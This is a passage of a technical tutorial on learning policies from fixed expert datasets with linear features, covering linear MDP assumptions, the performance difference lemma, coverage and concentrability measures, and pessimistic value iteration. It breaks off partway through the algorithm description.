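# Learning a policy from a fixed expert dataset with linear function approximation: coverage, concentrability and the remaining error

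## Demonstrations, linear features and the loss to be bounded

In offline policy learning, a program must learn to act well in a sequential task from a fixed record of someone else's behaviour. The record may come from a human driver, a hospital, a control program or a larger language model. The learner can reread the record, but it cannot act in the environment to see what happens or ask the recorded expert what to do in situations missing from the record. This restriction matters wherever trial and error is expensive or dangerous. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives clinical trials, online advertising and autonomous systems as examples.

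Most such tasks have too many situations for any dataset to contain them all. The simplest way to handle this is linear function approximation, which describes each situation-action pair by d known numbers and assumes that the quantities of interest are weighted sums of those numbers. The aim is then to bound how much worse the learned policy performs than the expert, or than some better policy, and to show how this loss depends on the data and the d numbers.

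### The decision process

The standard model is the episodic Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions and a horizon H, the number of steps in an episode. At step h, the learner in state s takes action a, collects a reward rₕ(s,a) between 0 and 1, and moves to a next state s′ with probability Pₕ(s′ | s,a). This probability does not depend on earlier states or actions.

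I will illustrate all the definitions with a cut-down version of CLIFF, a folklore MDP. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses CLIFF to show how one mistake can ruin an episode. The smaller version has two states, road and ditch, and horizon H = 3. Every episode starts on the road, where the action "keep" gives reward 1 and stays on the road, while "swerve" gives reward 0 and leads to the ditch. In the ditch, both actions give reward 0 and the agent stays there for the rest of the episode.

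A policy π gives the probability of each action at each step and state. The expert πᴱ is whichever policy generated the data, good or bad. In this example, the expert always keeps, while the learned policy π keeps with probability 0.9 and swerves with probability 0.1.

The return J(π) is the expected sum of rewards over an episode. The expert's return is 3, and the learned policy's is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 2.439. Suboptimality is the return of a specified comparison policy minus that of the learned policy, so against the expert it is 0.561. The comparison policy varies across the literature. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) compares with the optimal policy, while *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) compares with the expert.

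The Q-function Qₕ^π(s,a) is the expected total reward from step h to the end if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π. Averaging it over π's actions in state s gives the value Vₕ^π(s). At step 1 on the road, the Q-value of keeping is 3 for the expert and 2.71 for the learned policy, because the learned policy may still swerve later. The Q-value of swerving is 0 for both.

A Bellman backup carries values one step backwards in time. Given any guess f at the values of step h+1, it returns

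(Tₕ f)(s,a) = rₕ(s,a) + 𝔼[ maxₐ′ f(s′,a′) ], with s′ ~ Pₕ(· | s,a).

At step 3, keeping on the road is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. Backing up once gives the values for step 2, where keeping on the road is worth 1 + 1 = 2 and everything else is still worth 0. Starting from zero after the last step and backing up H times gives the optimal Q-function, Q⋆. Replacing the maximum in each backup with an average over π's actions gives Q^π instead.

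The occupancy dₕ^π(s,a) is the probability that policy π is in state s and takes action a at step h. The expert puts probability 1 on (road, keep) at every step. At step 3 the learned policy puts probability 0.729 on (road, keep), 0.081 on (road, swerve) and 0.19 on the ditch, which never appears in the expert's data.

Some papers use infinite episodes and discount rewards by a factor γ < 1 per step. In their results, 1/(1−γ) replaces H.

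### Two kinds of dataset

An offline reinforcement learning dataset consists of transitions (s, a, r, s′), whereas an offline imitation learning dataset has only the pairs (s, a), without the reward r or next state s′. This difference determines what the learner can achieve, even with unlimited data.

If the dataset includes rewards, a learner with unlimited data can determine the reward and next-state probabilities of every state-action pair the expert visits. It can then compare the recorded actions and pick the better ones. If the expert had been the erratic driver with the 10% swerve, the data would contain both actions and the learner would see that swerving gives no reward. It could then output the policy that always keeps, which has return 3 compared with the expert's 2.439.

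Without rewards, even unlimited data reveal only the expert's action probabilities in the states it visits, not whether those actions were good, because the same state-action pairs would appear if every reward r were really 1 − r. So the usual goal is to match the expert. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, ask for a policy whose return is within ε of the expert's under a true reward function that the learner never sees. The most direct method is behaviour cloning, which fits a policy to the expert's actions by supervised learning and therefore also copies the expert's mistakes, such as an erratic driver's swerves.

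Datasets also differ in whether they contain independent transitions or complete trajectories. Che distinguishes the two because some problems can be solved only with complete trajectories.

### Features and the ladder of linear assumptions

A feature map φ(s,a) turns each state-action pair into a vector of d known numbers. If each pair has its own coordinate, with a 1 there and 0 elsewhere, d equals the number of pairs, so the representation is no smaller than a table. Jamieson's lecture slides, *Linear Function Approximation*, list more useful choices, such as polynomial features or a fixed neural-network embedding. Two numbers are enough for the road example, with φ = (1,0) for (road, keep) and φ = (0,1) for the other three pairs.

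The data covariance Σ is the d×d average of φφᵀ over the data distribution. (Below, ∑ is an ordinary sum.) For the careful expert's data, the diagonal of Σ is (1, 0), so the second feature direction is missing. For the erratic driver's step-3 data, the diagonal is (0.729, 0.271), and both directions are present.

The literature has four main answers to what the features must represent. We can compare them by asking what must be true of two state-action pairs that share the same φ.

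The strongest assumption is the linear MDP. Rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in the features:

rₕ(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀθₕ and Pₕ(s′ | s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀμₕ(s′).

Here θₕ is an unknown vector, and μₕ(s′) is an unknown vector for each next state s′. Two state-action pairs with equal features must therefore have the same reward and the same probability of reaching every next state, which rules out any feature map that discards information about where an action leads. The road example meets this condition. The backup of any function f is linear in the features, since the expected value of f(s′) is φ(s,a)ᵀ∑ μₕ(s′)f(s′), summed over next states. Every policy's Q-function is linear for the same reason. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2019) relies on this property and distinguishes a linear MDP from a linear policy.

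Linear Bellman completeness asks less. Only the backups of linear functions need to be linear: for every vector θ there must be a vector θ′ such that, for all (s,a),

φ(s,a)ᵀθ′ = rₕ(s,a) + 𝔼[ maxₐ′ φ(s′,a′)ᵀθ ].

Under linear Bellman completeness, two state-action pairs with equal features may lead to different states, provided the maximum over actions of every linear function has the same expected value at the next state for both pairs. *Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics* (2024) points out that the condition also covers linear quadratic regulators, the classic control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, if the class is restricted to a convex subset of the linear functions. Completeness implies that Q⋆ is linear, because H backups starting from zero never leave the class. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stresses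 that adding a single function to a complete class can destroy completeness, because the new function's backup may fall outside the class, so richer features are not guaranteed to achieve completeness. Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error*, measure how badly the condition fails by the inherent Bellman error, the largest distance between the backup of a linear function and its best linear fit, which is zero under completeness.

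The third assumption is about policies. For every policy π and step h there is a vector θₕ^π with

Qₕ^π(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀθₕ^π for all (s,a).

Pairs with equal features may differ in reward and in destination, but their total future reward must agree whatever policy follows.

The weakest assumption requires only that one Q-function, usually Q⋆ or the expert's, be linear in the features, and places no other restriction on the MDP. Two state-action pairs with the same features must therefore have the same long-run value under that Q-function's policy.

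The two middle rungs of the ladder, completeness and all-policy linearity, do not imply each other. Zanette and colleagues proved this and showed that a linear MDP satisfies both conditions, but that neither condition makes an MDP linear.

Suppose that at step 1 "left" leads to state u and "right" to state v, both with reward 0 and feature 1. In both u and v, a good action has reward 1 and feature 1, and a bad action has reward 0 and feature 0. For any θ, the best linear value is the same in u and v, so completeness holds. But consider the policy that plays the good action in u and the bad one in v. Under this policy, left is worth 1 and right is worth 0 even though they have the same feature, so its Q-function is not linear.

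Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan (2025) give an example of the opposite case in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*. In the first state, "up" gives reward 1 and effectively ends the episode, while "down" gives reward 0.5 and leads to a state worth another 0.5 whichever action is taken there. Both first actions are worth 1 under every policy, so both can have feature 1, with feature 0.5 in the later state. But backing up the linear function with θ = 0 gives 1 for up and 0.5 for down, which no linear function can match because the two actions have the same feature. The example is deterministic, so randomness does not cause this failure, and *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) makes the same point about deterministic transitions in general. The failure comes from the later state, where the choice of action does not affect value. *Online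 RL in Linearly q^π-Realizable MDPs* (2023) uses the fact that skipping such states leaves a linear MDP.

Che draws the linear MDP as the exact overlap of the two middle assumptions, but the overlap is larger. Without the bad action at u and v above, both assumptions hold, yet left and right still have equal features and different destinations, so the MDP is not linear. The distinction between the two assumptions also matters in practice. All-policy linearity makes both Q⋆ and a mediocre expert's Q-function linear, while completeness guarantees this only for Q⋆.

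Policy realizability is an assumption about the expert's behaviour rather than about values. It requires πᴱ to belong to the class of policies that the learner searches. Moulin and colleagues doubt that this holds for human demonstrators, who can be inconsistent, change over time, or react to things that the recorded state omits.

### The performance difference lemma

Nearly every bound in this subject starts from an identity that expresses the gap between two policies' returns as a sum of one-step differences. The literature credits it to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford (2002).

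Take any two policies π′ and π, and follow an episode that π′ generates. The value V^π after the last step is zero, so the increments Vₕ₊₁^π(sₕ₊₁) − Vₕ^π(sₕ) add up to −V₁^π(s₁), whose expectation is −J(π). Hence, with the expectation under π′,

J(π′) − J(π) = 𝔼 ∑ₕ [ rₕ + Vₕ₊₁^π(sₕ₊₁) − Vₕ^π(sₕ) ].

Given sₕ and aₕ, the first two terms average to Qₕ^π(sₕ,aₕ). This leaves

J(π′) − J(π) = ∑ₕ 𝔼[ Qₕ^π(s,a) − Vₕ^π(s) ], with (s,a) ~ dₕ^π′,

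which is the lemma. Now let one of the two policies be the expert. Setting π′ = πᴱ gives the gap under the expert's occupancy, with the learner's Q-function:

J(πᴱ) − J(π) = ∑ₕ 𝔼[ Qₕ^π(s,a) − Vₕ^π(s) ], with (s,a) ~ dₕᴱ.

Swapping the roles and changing the sign gives the same gap under the learner's occupancy, with the expert's Q-function:

J(πᴱ) − J(π) = ∑ₕ 𝔼[ Vₕᴱ(s) − Qₕᴱ(s,a) ], with (s,a) ~ dₕ^π.

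On the road, the first form contributes 0.271, 0.19 and 0.1 at the three steps. In the second form, a swerve loses the expert's remaining return, which is 3, 2 or 1. The learner is still on the road with probability 1, 0.9 and 0.81, and from there it swerves with probability 0.1, so the contributions are 0.3, 0.18 and 0.081. Both sums are 0.561.

In the first form, the states and actions come from the expert, so a fixed dataset can estimate the average directly. The unknown is the learner's own Q-function, which changes with every candidate policy, so the features must represent the Q-functions of all the policies the learner might try. This is the all-policy linearity assumption. In the second form, the only unknown function is the expert's Q-function, which is a much weaker requirement on the features. But the average is over states the learner visits, and Swamy and colleagues note that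 estimating it takes fresh rollouts and an expert who answers questions, neither of which is available with a fixed dataset. Viano and colleagues proved that any offline imitation method can need a number of demonstrations that grows with the number of states if it may assume only that its class contains the expert's Q-function, even with H = 2 and only two candidate Q-functions. An offline method must therefore assume more about values, assume something about the expert's policy, or, when rewards are recorded, require data that cover the states a good policy would visit.

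All-policy linearity also shows how d can take the place of the number of states. Write φ(s,π) for the average feature vector of π's actions in s. The first form becomes

J(πᴱ) − J(π) = ∑ₕ (θₕ^π)ᵀ 𝔼[ φ(s,a) − φ(s,π) ], with (s,a) ~ dₕᴱ.

If the learner's actions have the same average features as the expert's at every step, the gap is zero whatever the unknown rewards are. The learner can therefore match Hd averages instead of copying the expert state by state.

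### Three sources of loss

Suppose a learner with recorded rewards estimates a backup by least squares, and the backup really is linear with coefficient vector w. Jamieson shows that, with n samples at fixed design points and fresh samples for each step, the estimate ŵ satisfies, up to constants and logarithms,

| φ(s,a)ᵀ(ŵ − w) | ≤ H √d · √( φ(s,a)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ(s,a) / n ).

The factor 1/√n is the loss from finite data. Four times as many demonstrations halve it.

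The quantity φᵀΣ⁻¹φ is the loss from uncovered directions. For the direction (0,1), it is about 3.7 on the erratic driver's step-3 data. On the careful expert's data it is infinite, and a million more careful episodes would not change that, because none of them would contain a swerve. Whether this is a problem depends on which policy the learner wants to evaluate or match. The concentrability coefficient, the largest ratio between a policy's occupancy and the data distribution, measures the same lack of coverage over individual state-action pairs. The usual defence is pessimism, which scores actions by a lower confidence bound.

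The formula has no term for the third loss because it assumes that some vector w represents the truth exactly, which is impossible if the features are inadequate. If keep and swerve share a feature vector but have different true values, least squares predicts the same number for both, however many episodes of either kind the dataset contains. Each later backup starts from that wrong number, so the bias can compound over the H steps.

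## How coverage is measured

A coverage measure is a number that grows as the data become less relevant to the policy being evaluated.

The number enters the error bounds through an identity close to the performance difference lemma. Let f be a learner's estimate of π's Q-function, set to zero after the last step, and let T^π be the Bellman backup that averages over π's actions instead of taking the maximum. The return that f predicts for π then misses the true return by

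For a policy π with expected return J(π), the error in the return predicted by value functions f₁, …, f_H (with f_{H+1} = 0) is the sum of their expected Bellman errors over the steps h, so 𝔼[ f₁(s₁,a₁) ] − J(π) = ∑ₕ 𝔼[ fₕ − Tₕ^π fₕ₊₁ ]. On the left, a₁ is drawn from π. On the right, (s,a) is drawn from dₕ^π, the distribution of state-action pairs that π visits at step h.

The difference fₕ − Tₕ^π fₕ₊₁ is the Bellman error, the amount by which f disagrees with its own backup. The identity averages it over the pairs that π visits, whereas least squares makes its square small over the pairs in the data. Suppose that a number C satisfies

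( 𝔼_π[ξ] )² ≤ C · 𝔼_D[ξ²]

for every Bellman error ξ that can arise, where 𝔼_π averages over π's occupancy and 𝔼_D over the data distribution dᴰ. The error in the predicted return then shrinks like √(C/n), as Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, show. Roughly speaking, n recorded transitions are worth n/C transitions from π itself. Each measure below supplies such a C, and each applies to one step at a time, so the formulas omit h.

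### Ratios between occupancies

The crudest measure is all-policy concentrability:

C_all = max over π, s and a of d^π(s,a) / dᴰ(s,a).

A concentrability coefficient of 20 means that no policy visits any state-action pair more than 20 times as often as that pair appears in the data. If some policy can reach a pair that never appears in the data, the coefficient is infinite.

The condition comes from work on simulators, where the learner chooses the states to sample and can try every action there. Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, start from an assumption that Munos introduced in 2003: no action leads to any next state with more than C times the probability that the sampling distribution gives that state. In a continuous state space sampled with a density, this excludes deterministic dynamics, because a certain transition puts all its probability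 on one point. They therefore also use a weaker condition. Let c(m) be the largest ratio between the state distribution after m steps, under any sequence of m policies, and the sampling distribution. They require only that

(1−γ)² ∑ₘ m γᵐ⁻¹ c(m)

be finite. The weights add up to one, so this is an average of c(m) over future steps, and c(m) may grow as long as discounting outpaces it. If c(m) = 1.05ᵐ, the average is finite for γ = 0.9 and infinite for γ = 0.99. The condition is weaker because a bound of C on every single transition also bounds the last of any m transitions, so that c(m) ≤ C.

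In some MDPs, even the best data distribution has a large C_all. Jiang and Xie give the example of a deterministic tree in which every action leads to a new state. With A actions and H steps, the A^H paths end in different state-action pairs, and some policy reaches each pair with certainty. The data distribution has to divide its probability among all of them, so at least one ratio is A^H or more. With two actions and 20 steps, that is over a million. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) shows that the smallest achievable coefficient at a given step is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the highest probability with which any policy reaches each pair. In a linear MDP, the linear structure keeps this sum small, so some data distribution always achieves C_all ≤ A·d, however many states there are.

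A learner needs this much coverage if it simply picks the policy with the highest estimated return, since one badly overestimated policy is enough to mislead it. Pessimism removes the need, and leaves only the comparison policy to cover. The corresponding measure is single-policy concentrability:

C(π) = max over s and a of d^π(s,a) / dᴰ(s,a), for one fixed π.

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, write C* for the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the optimal policy visits a pair to how often the pair appears in the data. They note that any other comparison policy can be used instead. C* is at least 1 because both distributions sum to 1, so a ratio below 1 at one pair forces a ratio above 1 at another. It equals 1 exactly when the data come entirely from the comparison policy. If a tenth of the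 episodes come from that policy, C* is at most 10, whatever the other episodes contain.

A dataset's coefficient can vary widely with the comparison policy. The erratic driver's data have a coefficient of 1 for the erratic driver. For the policy that always keeps, the ratio at step h is 1/0.9ʰ, because the driver has kept h times in a row with probability 0.9ʰ. This ratio is 1.37 at step 3 and 8.2 at step 20. In terms of coverage, competing with the demonstrator is therefore easier than competing with a policy that repeatedly corrects it. A coefficient near 1 affects both the constant in the error and how fast the error falls with n.

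Comparing occupancies requires much less coverage than comparing whole trajectories. Importance sampling, which reweights each recorded episode by its relative probability under π, has to cover every sequence of actions. Jiang and Xie give an example with one state and two actions, where the data are collected by choosing actions uniformly at random. For a policy that always plays one action, the trajectory ratio is 2^H, whereas the occupancy ratio is 2.

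The maximum ratio can still exaggerate. Suppose the comparison policy visits one pair with probability 0.01 and another with probability 0.99, while the data contain them with probabilities 0.0001 and 0.9999. The largest ratio is 100, but it concerns a pair that hardly affects the return. Averaging the squared ratio over the data gives a finer measure:

𝔼_D[ (d^π/dᴰ)² ] = ∑ d^π(s,a)² / dᴰ(s,a).

Here it equals about 1.98. It never exceeds C(π), and it satisfies the inequality above for C for any function ξ. Chen and colleagues describe another refinement, the clipped coefficient, which caps d^π(s,a) in the numerator at 1/S, where S is the number of states. With uniform data over S states and A actions, a policy that stays in one state has an ordinary coefficient of S·A and a clipped coefficient of at most A.

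### Feature directions instead of pairs

All these ratios treat a pair missing from the data as unknown, even if its value can be predicted from the features. Suppose a one-step problem has three actions with feature vectors a1 = (1,0), a2 = (0,1) and a3 = (0.8,0.6), and the data contain a1 950 times, a2 50 times and a3 never. The density ratio for the policy that always plays a3 is then 1/0, which is infinite.

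But if rewards are linear in the features, the mean reward of a3 is 0.8 times that of a1 plus 0.6 times that of a2, and the data contain both. The covariance Σ is diagonal with entries 0.95 and 0.05, so for a3

φᵀΣ⁻¹φ = 0.64/0.95 + 0.36/0.05 ≈ 0.67 + 7.2 ≈ 7.9.

This number determines the variance of the least-squares estimate of a3's reward. If each recorded reward has noise variance σ², the estimate has variance σ²(0.64/950 + 0.36/50), or about 7.9σ²/1000. The 1,000 recorded plays are therefore as informative about a3 as 127 plays of a3 itself. Most of the variance comes from the second feature, which only 50 plays measure. An even split between a1 and a2 would have reduced 7.9 to 2.

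Without a2, a1 is the only action in the data. The covariance Σ then has diagonal entries 1 and 0, so it is singular and has no inverse. The data determine the first reward coefficient but don't constrain the second, so every prediction for a3 fits them equally well. When Σ is singular, φᵀΣ⁻¹φ counts as infinite if φ lies outside the span of the recorded features. If φ lies inside the span, the pseudo-inverse, which inverts Σ only on that span, replaces Σ⁻¹.

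| Policy | Density ratio, 950 a1 and 50 a2 | φᵀΣ⁻¹φ, same data | Density ratio, a1 only | φᵀΣ⁻¹φ, a1 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always a1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1 | 1 |
| always a2 | 20 | 20 | infinite | infinite |
| always a3 | infinite | 7.9 | infinite | infinite |

The simplest condition on feature coverage is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue, λ_min(Σ). For a unit vector u, the quantity uᵀΣu is the average of (uᵀφ)² over the data, and λ_min(Σ) is its value in the least represented direction. If no feature vector is longer than 1, then

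φᵀΣ⁻¹φ ≤ 1/λ_min(Σ) for every state-action pair,

so a single number covers every policy. In the example with both actions, λ_min is 0.05 and the bound is 20, which is exact for a2 and nearly twenty times too large for a1.

The eigenvalue also depends on the units of the features. Multiplying the second feature by 10 raises λ_min from 0.05 to 0.95, although the data are no better. The longest feature vector then has length 10, so the bound on φᵀΣ⁻¹φ becomes 100/0.95, or about 105, but φᵀΣ⁻¹φ itself is the same in any units. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Huang and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection to the smallest singular value of a related matrix that appears in other bounds.

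The expected width limits attention to the directions that one policy uses:

W(π) = 𝔼_π[ √( φ(s,a)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ(s,a) ) ].

Up to a factor of 1/√n, the square root is the width of the least-squares error bar for a state-action pair, and W(π) is the average of this square root over the pairs that π visits. For the policy that always plays a3, W(π) = √7.9 ≈ 2.8. A pair that π rarely visits contributes little to W(π) even if its error bar is wide, but the feature vector of every pair that π visits must lie in the span of the feature vectors in the data.

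The finest measure in common use needs only the average feature vector φ^π = 𝔼_π[φ(s,a)]:

(φ^π)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ^π.

Amortila and colleagues call (φ^π)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ^π the tightest known coverage parameter for estimating a return with linear features. If every Bellman error is linear, ξ = wᵀφ, then 𝔼_π[ξ] = wᵀφ^π and 𝔼_D[ξ²] = wᵀΣw. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the largest value of (wᵀφ^π)²/(wᵀΣw) is (φ^π)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ^π, so this is the smallest C for which 𝔼_π[ξ]² ≤ C·𝔼_D[ξ²] holds for all w.

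The mean-feature measure can be smaller than the expected width W(π) because errors on different state-action pairs can cancel. Suppose the data contain only the feature vector (1,0), while π visits (1,1) and (1,−1) equally often. Neither vector is in the span of the data, so W(π) is infinite. Their average is (1,0), so the mean-feature measure is 1. An error in the second coefficient overestimates one pair by as much as it underestimates the other, so the predicted return is still correct. The estimates for the individual pairs may still be far off, so a learner that has to rank actions in each state cannot rely on this cancellation. Jiang and Xie likewise note that mean-feature coverage guarantees an accurate return estimate, but an accurate Q-function requires coverage of the squared errors.

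### Which measure implies which

The link between density ratios and features is the relative condition number

κ(π) = max over u of uᵀΣ_π u / uᵀΣu, where Σ_π = 𝔼_π[φφᵀ].

It is the largest factor by which π uses some feature direction more heavily than the data do. Both Σ_π and Σ are averages of the same matrices φφᵀ, weighted by d^π and dᴰ. If d^π is at most C times dᴰ everywhere, Σ_π is therefore at most C times Σ in every direction, and κ(π) ≤ C(π). Since the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, (uᵀφ^π)² ≤ uᵀΣ_π u, which puts the mean-feature measure below κ(π). Altogether

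(φ^π)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ^π ≤ κ(π) ≤ C(π) ≤ C_all.

The expected width lies on a side branch:

(φ^π)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ^π ≤ W(π)² ≤ d·κ(π).

The left inequality holds because the length of an average vector is at most the average length. The right inequality holds because W(π)² is at most 𝔼_π[φᵀΣ⁻¹φ], which is the trace of Σ⁻¹Σ_π, a sum of d eigenvalues that are each at most κ(π). The factor d is sometimes needed. With one feature per state-action pair and data from a policy that visits N pairs equally often, the density ratio for that policy is 1 and W² is N. The width is finite in more cases than the density ratio, but it can be larger.

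The smallest eigenvalue bounds all three feature measures, since κ(π) and W(π)² are both at most 1/λ_min(Σ) when features have length at most 1. A positive smallest eigenvalue and finite single-policy concentrability do not imply each other. The data with both actions have a positive eigenvalue but an infinite density ratio for the policy that always plays a3. The data with a1 alone have a zero eigenvalue but a density ratio of 1 for the policy that always plays a1. Finite all-policy concentrability does imply a positive eigenvalue if the available policies together reach every feature direction, because λ_min(Σ) is at least λ_min(Σ_mix)/C_all for any mixture of policies with covariance Σ_mix.

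### Why demonstrations usually have a singular covariance

A covariance matrix is singular whenever some linear combination of features is zero in every recorded pair, and competent behaviour often produces such combinations. If each action has its own block of features, the block for an action the expert never takes is always zero. A feature that indicates a near-collision is always zero in data from a driver who never has one.

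The feature covariance matrix can be singular even when no action is missing from the data. Suppose that the features are a car's offset x from the middle of the lane and the steering angle a, and that the expert always steers by a = −0.5x. Both features vary across the data, but every recorded vector (x, a) is a multiple of (1, −0.5), so the data cannot separate the effect of being off-centre from the effect of steering. A more consistent expert makes the problem worse, because the missing direction is covered only if steering varies at the same offset.

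Directions missing from the data do not affect evaluation of the expert. If uᵀΣu = 0, then uᵀφ is zero at every pair the expert visits, so an error in the coefficients along u does not change the predicted values there. If the population of expert episodes stands in for the data, C(πᴱ) and κ(πᴱ) are both 1 and the mean-feature measure is at most 1. The average of φᵀΣ⁻¹φ over the expert's pairs equals the rank of Σ, the number of directions the data span, which is at most d. The expert's expected width is therefore at most √d, even if Σ is singular.

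Eigenvalue conditions therefore suit exploratory data, collected with the aim of trying everything. Rashidinejad and colleagues place datasets on a spectrum from pure expert data to uniform coverage, and a lower bound on λ_min(Σ) belongs at the uniform end. For demonstrations, this condition usually gives no guarantee, and any guarantee it does give is too weak. If an expert plays a1 95% of the time and a2 otherwise, λ_min = 0.05, and a bound based on 1/λ_min overstates the error of evaluating a1 by a factor of √19. The mismatch grows with the size of the problem. With one feature per state-action pair, λ_min is the probability of the rarest pair in the data, so 10,000 states and 10 actions give 1/λ_min ≥ 100,000 even for perfectly uniform data, whereas C(πᴱ) stays at 1.

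The expert data perfectly cover only the expert and policies that use the same feature directions. In the steering example, a policy that steers by a = −0.8x lies outside the span of those directions, so the learner could not compare it with the expert however many more expert demonstrations it had.

### Attempts at one definition

With so many measures in use, several researchers have looked for one definition that yields the others as special cases. Generalized concentrability replaces individual pairs with the functions that the learner could get wrong. For a class F of candidate value functions, it is

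C_gen(π) = max over f in F of 𝔼_π[ (f − T^π f)² ] / 𝔼_D[ (f − T^π f)² ].

If the Bellman errors can be any functions, the maximum is attained at the worst state-action pair and equals C(π). If they are linear in the features, it is at most κ(π). The same formula therefore applies to tables, linear features and neural networks, but evaluating it requires knowing which Bellman errors the function class can produce.

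Nguyen-Tang and Arora, in *On Sample-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning*, go further with a measure they call data diversity. It differs from generalized concentrability in two ways. It squares the average error under π instead of averaging the squared error, and it permits a small tolerance ε. Their C(π; ε) is the smallest C for which

( 𝔼_π[g] )² ≤ C · 𝔼_D[g²] + ε

holds at every step for every g that is a difference of two functions in F. Under Bellman completeness, every Bellman error is such a difference. With ε = 0 and linear functions, the definition reduces to the mean-feature measure, and with arbitrary functions it reduces to the average squared density ratio. Nguyen-Tang and Arora show that it is never larger than single-policy concentrability, the relative condition number or the ratio of squared Bellman errors.

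A tiny uncovered part can make all the earlier measures infinite, and the tolerance deals with this weakness. Suppose the data contain only a1, and the comparison policy plays a1 99% of the time and a2 1% of the time. Its average feature vector (0.99, 0.01) lies outside the span of the data, so even the mean-feature measure is infinite. If the coefficients of functions in F lie between −1 and 1, the coefficients of their differences lie between −2 and 2. The uncovered coefficient can then change the average by at most 0.02, and C = 2 works with ε = 0.0008. Nguyen-Tang and Arora's bounds set ε to 1/√K for K episodes, so the measure stays at 2 or below up to about 1.5 million episodes. It becomes infinite only beyond 6 million, when the statistical error is small enough for the missing 1% to matter.

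A single definition of coverage seems unlikely to suit every purpose. Xie and colleagues proved that, under Bellman completeness, a learner that can interact with the environment can explore efficiently if some data distribution has a small C_all, even if the learner doesn't know that distribution. They also proved that the weaker conditions, including single-policy concentrability and those based on Bellman errors, are not enough for efficient exploration, though they are enough for learning from a fixed dataset.

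The linear measures also assume that every Bellman error is linear in the features, which the mean-feature argument requires. This holds if T^π maps linear functions to linear functions, as it does in a linear MDP. When only π's own Q-function is linear, covering the average feature vector under π's true occupancy is no longer the right condition, and Amortila and colleagues instead use a quantity they call feature-dynamics coverage.

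## Pessimistic value iteration and its error bound

Pessimistic value iteration is the standard way to learn in a linear MDP when the data cover only the comparison policy. Jin, Yang and Wang introduced it in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020), and their analysis starts with an exact decomposition of a learned policy's loss into its sources.

### Why greedy learning fails on a fixed dataset

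Suppose a one-step problem has 101 actions, and the recorded rewards have Gaussian noise of variance 1. One action has mean reward 0.5 and appears 10,000 times in the data. The other 100 have mean reward 0 and appear once each. A greedy learner averages the recorded rewards for each action and picks the action with the highest average. The good action's average is within a few hundredths of 0.5, but the largest of the other 100 recorded rewards is typically about 2.5. The learner therefore almost always picks an action with mean reward 0 and loses 0.5 in expected reward. Another million recordings of the good action would not help, because its estimate is already accurate.

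For longer episodes, let π be the comparison policy and π̂ the learned one, and fix the start state s₁. The learner has estimated Q-functions Q̂ₕ, and V̂ₕ(s) is the average of Q̂ₕ(s,·) over π̂'s actions. Define the underestimate at a state-action pair as

ιₕ(s,a) = rₕ(s,a) + 𝔼[ V̂ₕ₊₁(s′) ] − Q̂ₕ(s,a).

This is the Bellman error with its sign reversed. It is positive where the learner's estimate is below its own backup. The telescoping argument behind the performance difference lemma gives, for any policy π′,

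J(π′) − V̂₁(s₁) = ∑ₕ 𝔼_π′[ ιₕ(s,a) + Q̂ₕ(s,a) − V̂ₕ(s) ].

Write this identity once for π and once for π̂, and subtract. Under π̂ the difference Q̂ₕ − V̂ₕ averages to zero, which leaves

J(π) − J(π̂) = −∑ₕ 𝔼_π̂[ιₕ] + ∑ₕ 𝔼_π[ιₕ] + ∑ₕ 𝔼_π[ Q̂ₕ(s,a) − V̂ₕ(s) ].

Jin and colleagues call −∑ₕ 𝔼_π̂[ιₕ] the spurious correlation, ∑ₕ 𝔼_π[ιₕ] the intrinsic uncertainty, and the remaining sum the optimization error. For a greedy learner, the optimization error is never positive because V̂ₕ(s) is the largest of the Q̂ₕ(s,a). The intrinsic uncertainty averages over a policy π that does not depend on the data, so nothing makes errors of one sign accumulate along its trajectories. The spurious correlation averages over π̂, which the learner selected using the same data that produced the errors, so π̂ tends to take actions whose values are overestimated.

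In the 101-action problem, the three quantities are about 2.5, 0 and −2.0, which add up to the loss of 0.5. Only the first, the spurious correlation, increases the loss.

Subtracting 3/√N from the average of an action recorded N times gives the good action a score of 0.47. A worthless action beats it only if its single reading exceeds 3.47, which happens to at least one of the 100 in fewer than 3% of datasets. Learners that can explore often *add* such a term instead, because they then try overrated actions and correct their estimates. Jiang and Xie describe pessimism as the opposite, because it keeps the learner close to the data, where offline estimates are reliable.

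### The algorithm for linear MDPs

The algorithm works backwards from the last step. It starts with V̂_{H+1} = 0 and does the following at h = H, H−1, …, 1:

1. **Ridge regression.** Using the n recorded transitions at step h, compute Λₕ = ∑ φφᵀ + λI and ŵₕ = Λₕ⁻¹ ∑ φ·( r + V̂ₕ₊₁(s′) ). The vector φᵀŵₕ estimates the backup of V̂ₕ₊₁, and λ is the ridge parameter, which Jin and colleagues set to 1.
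2. **Penalty.** Compute Γₕ(s,a) = β√( φ(s,a)ᵀΛₕ⁻¹φ(s,a) ), for a constant β that the analysis fixes.
3. **Truncation.** Set Q̂ₕ(s,a) to φ(s,a)ᵀŵₕ − Γₕ(s,a), raise it to 0 if it is negative, and lower it to H−h+1 if it is larger than that.
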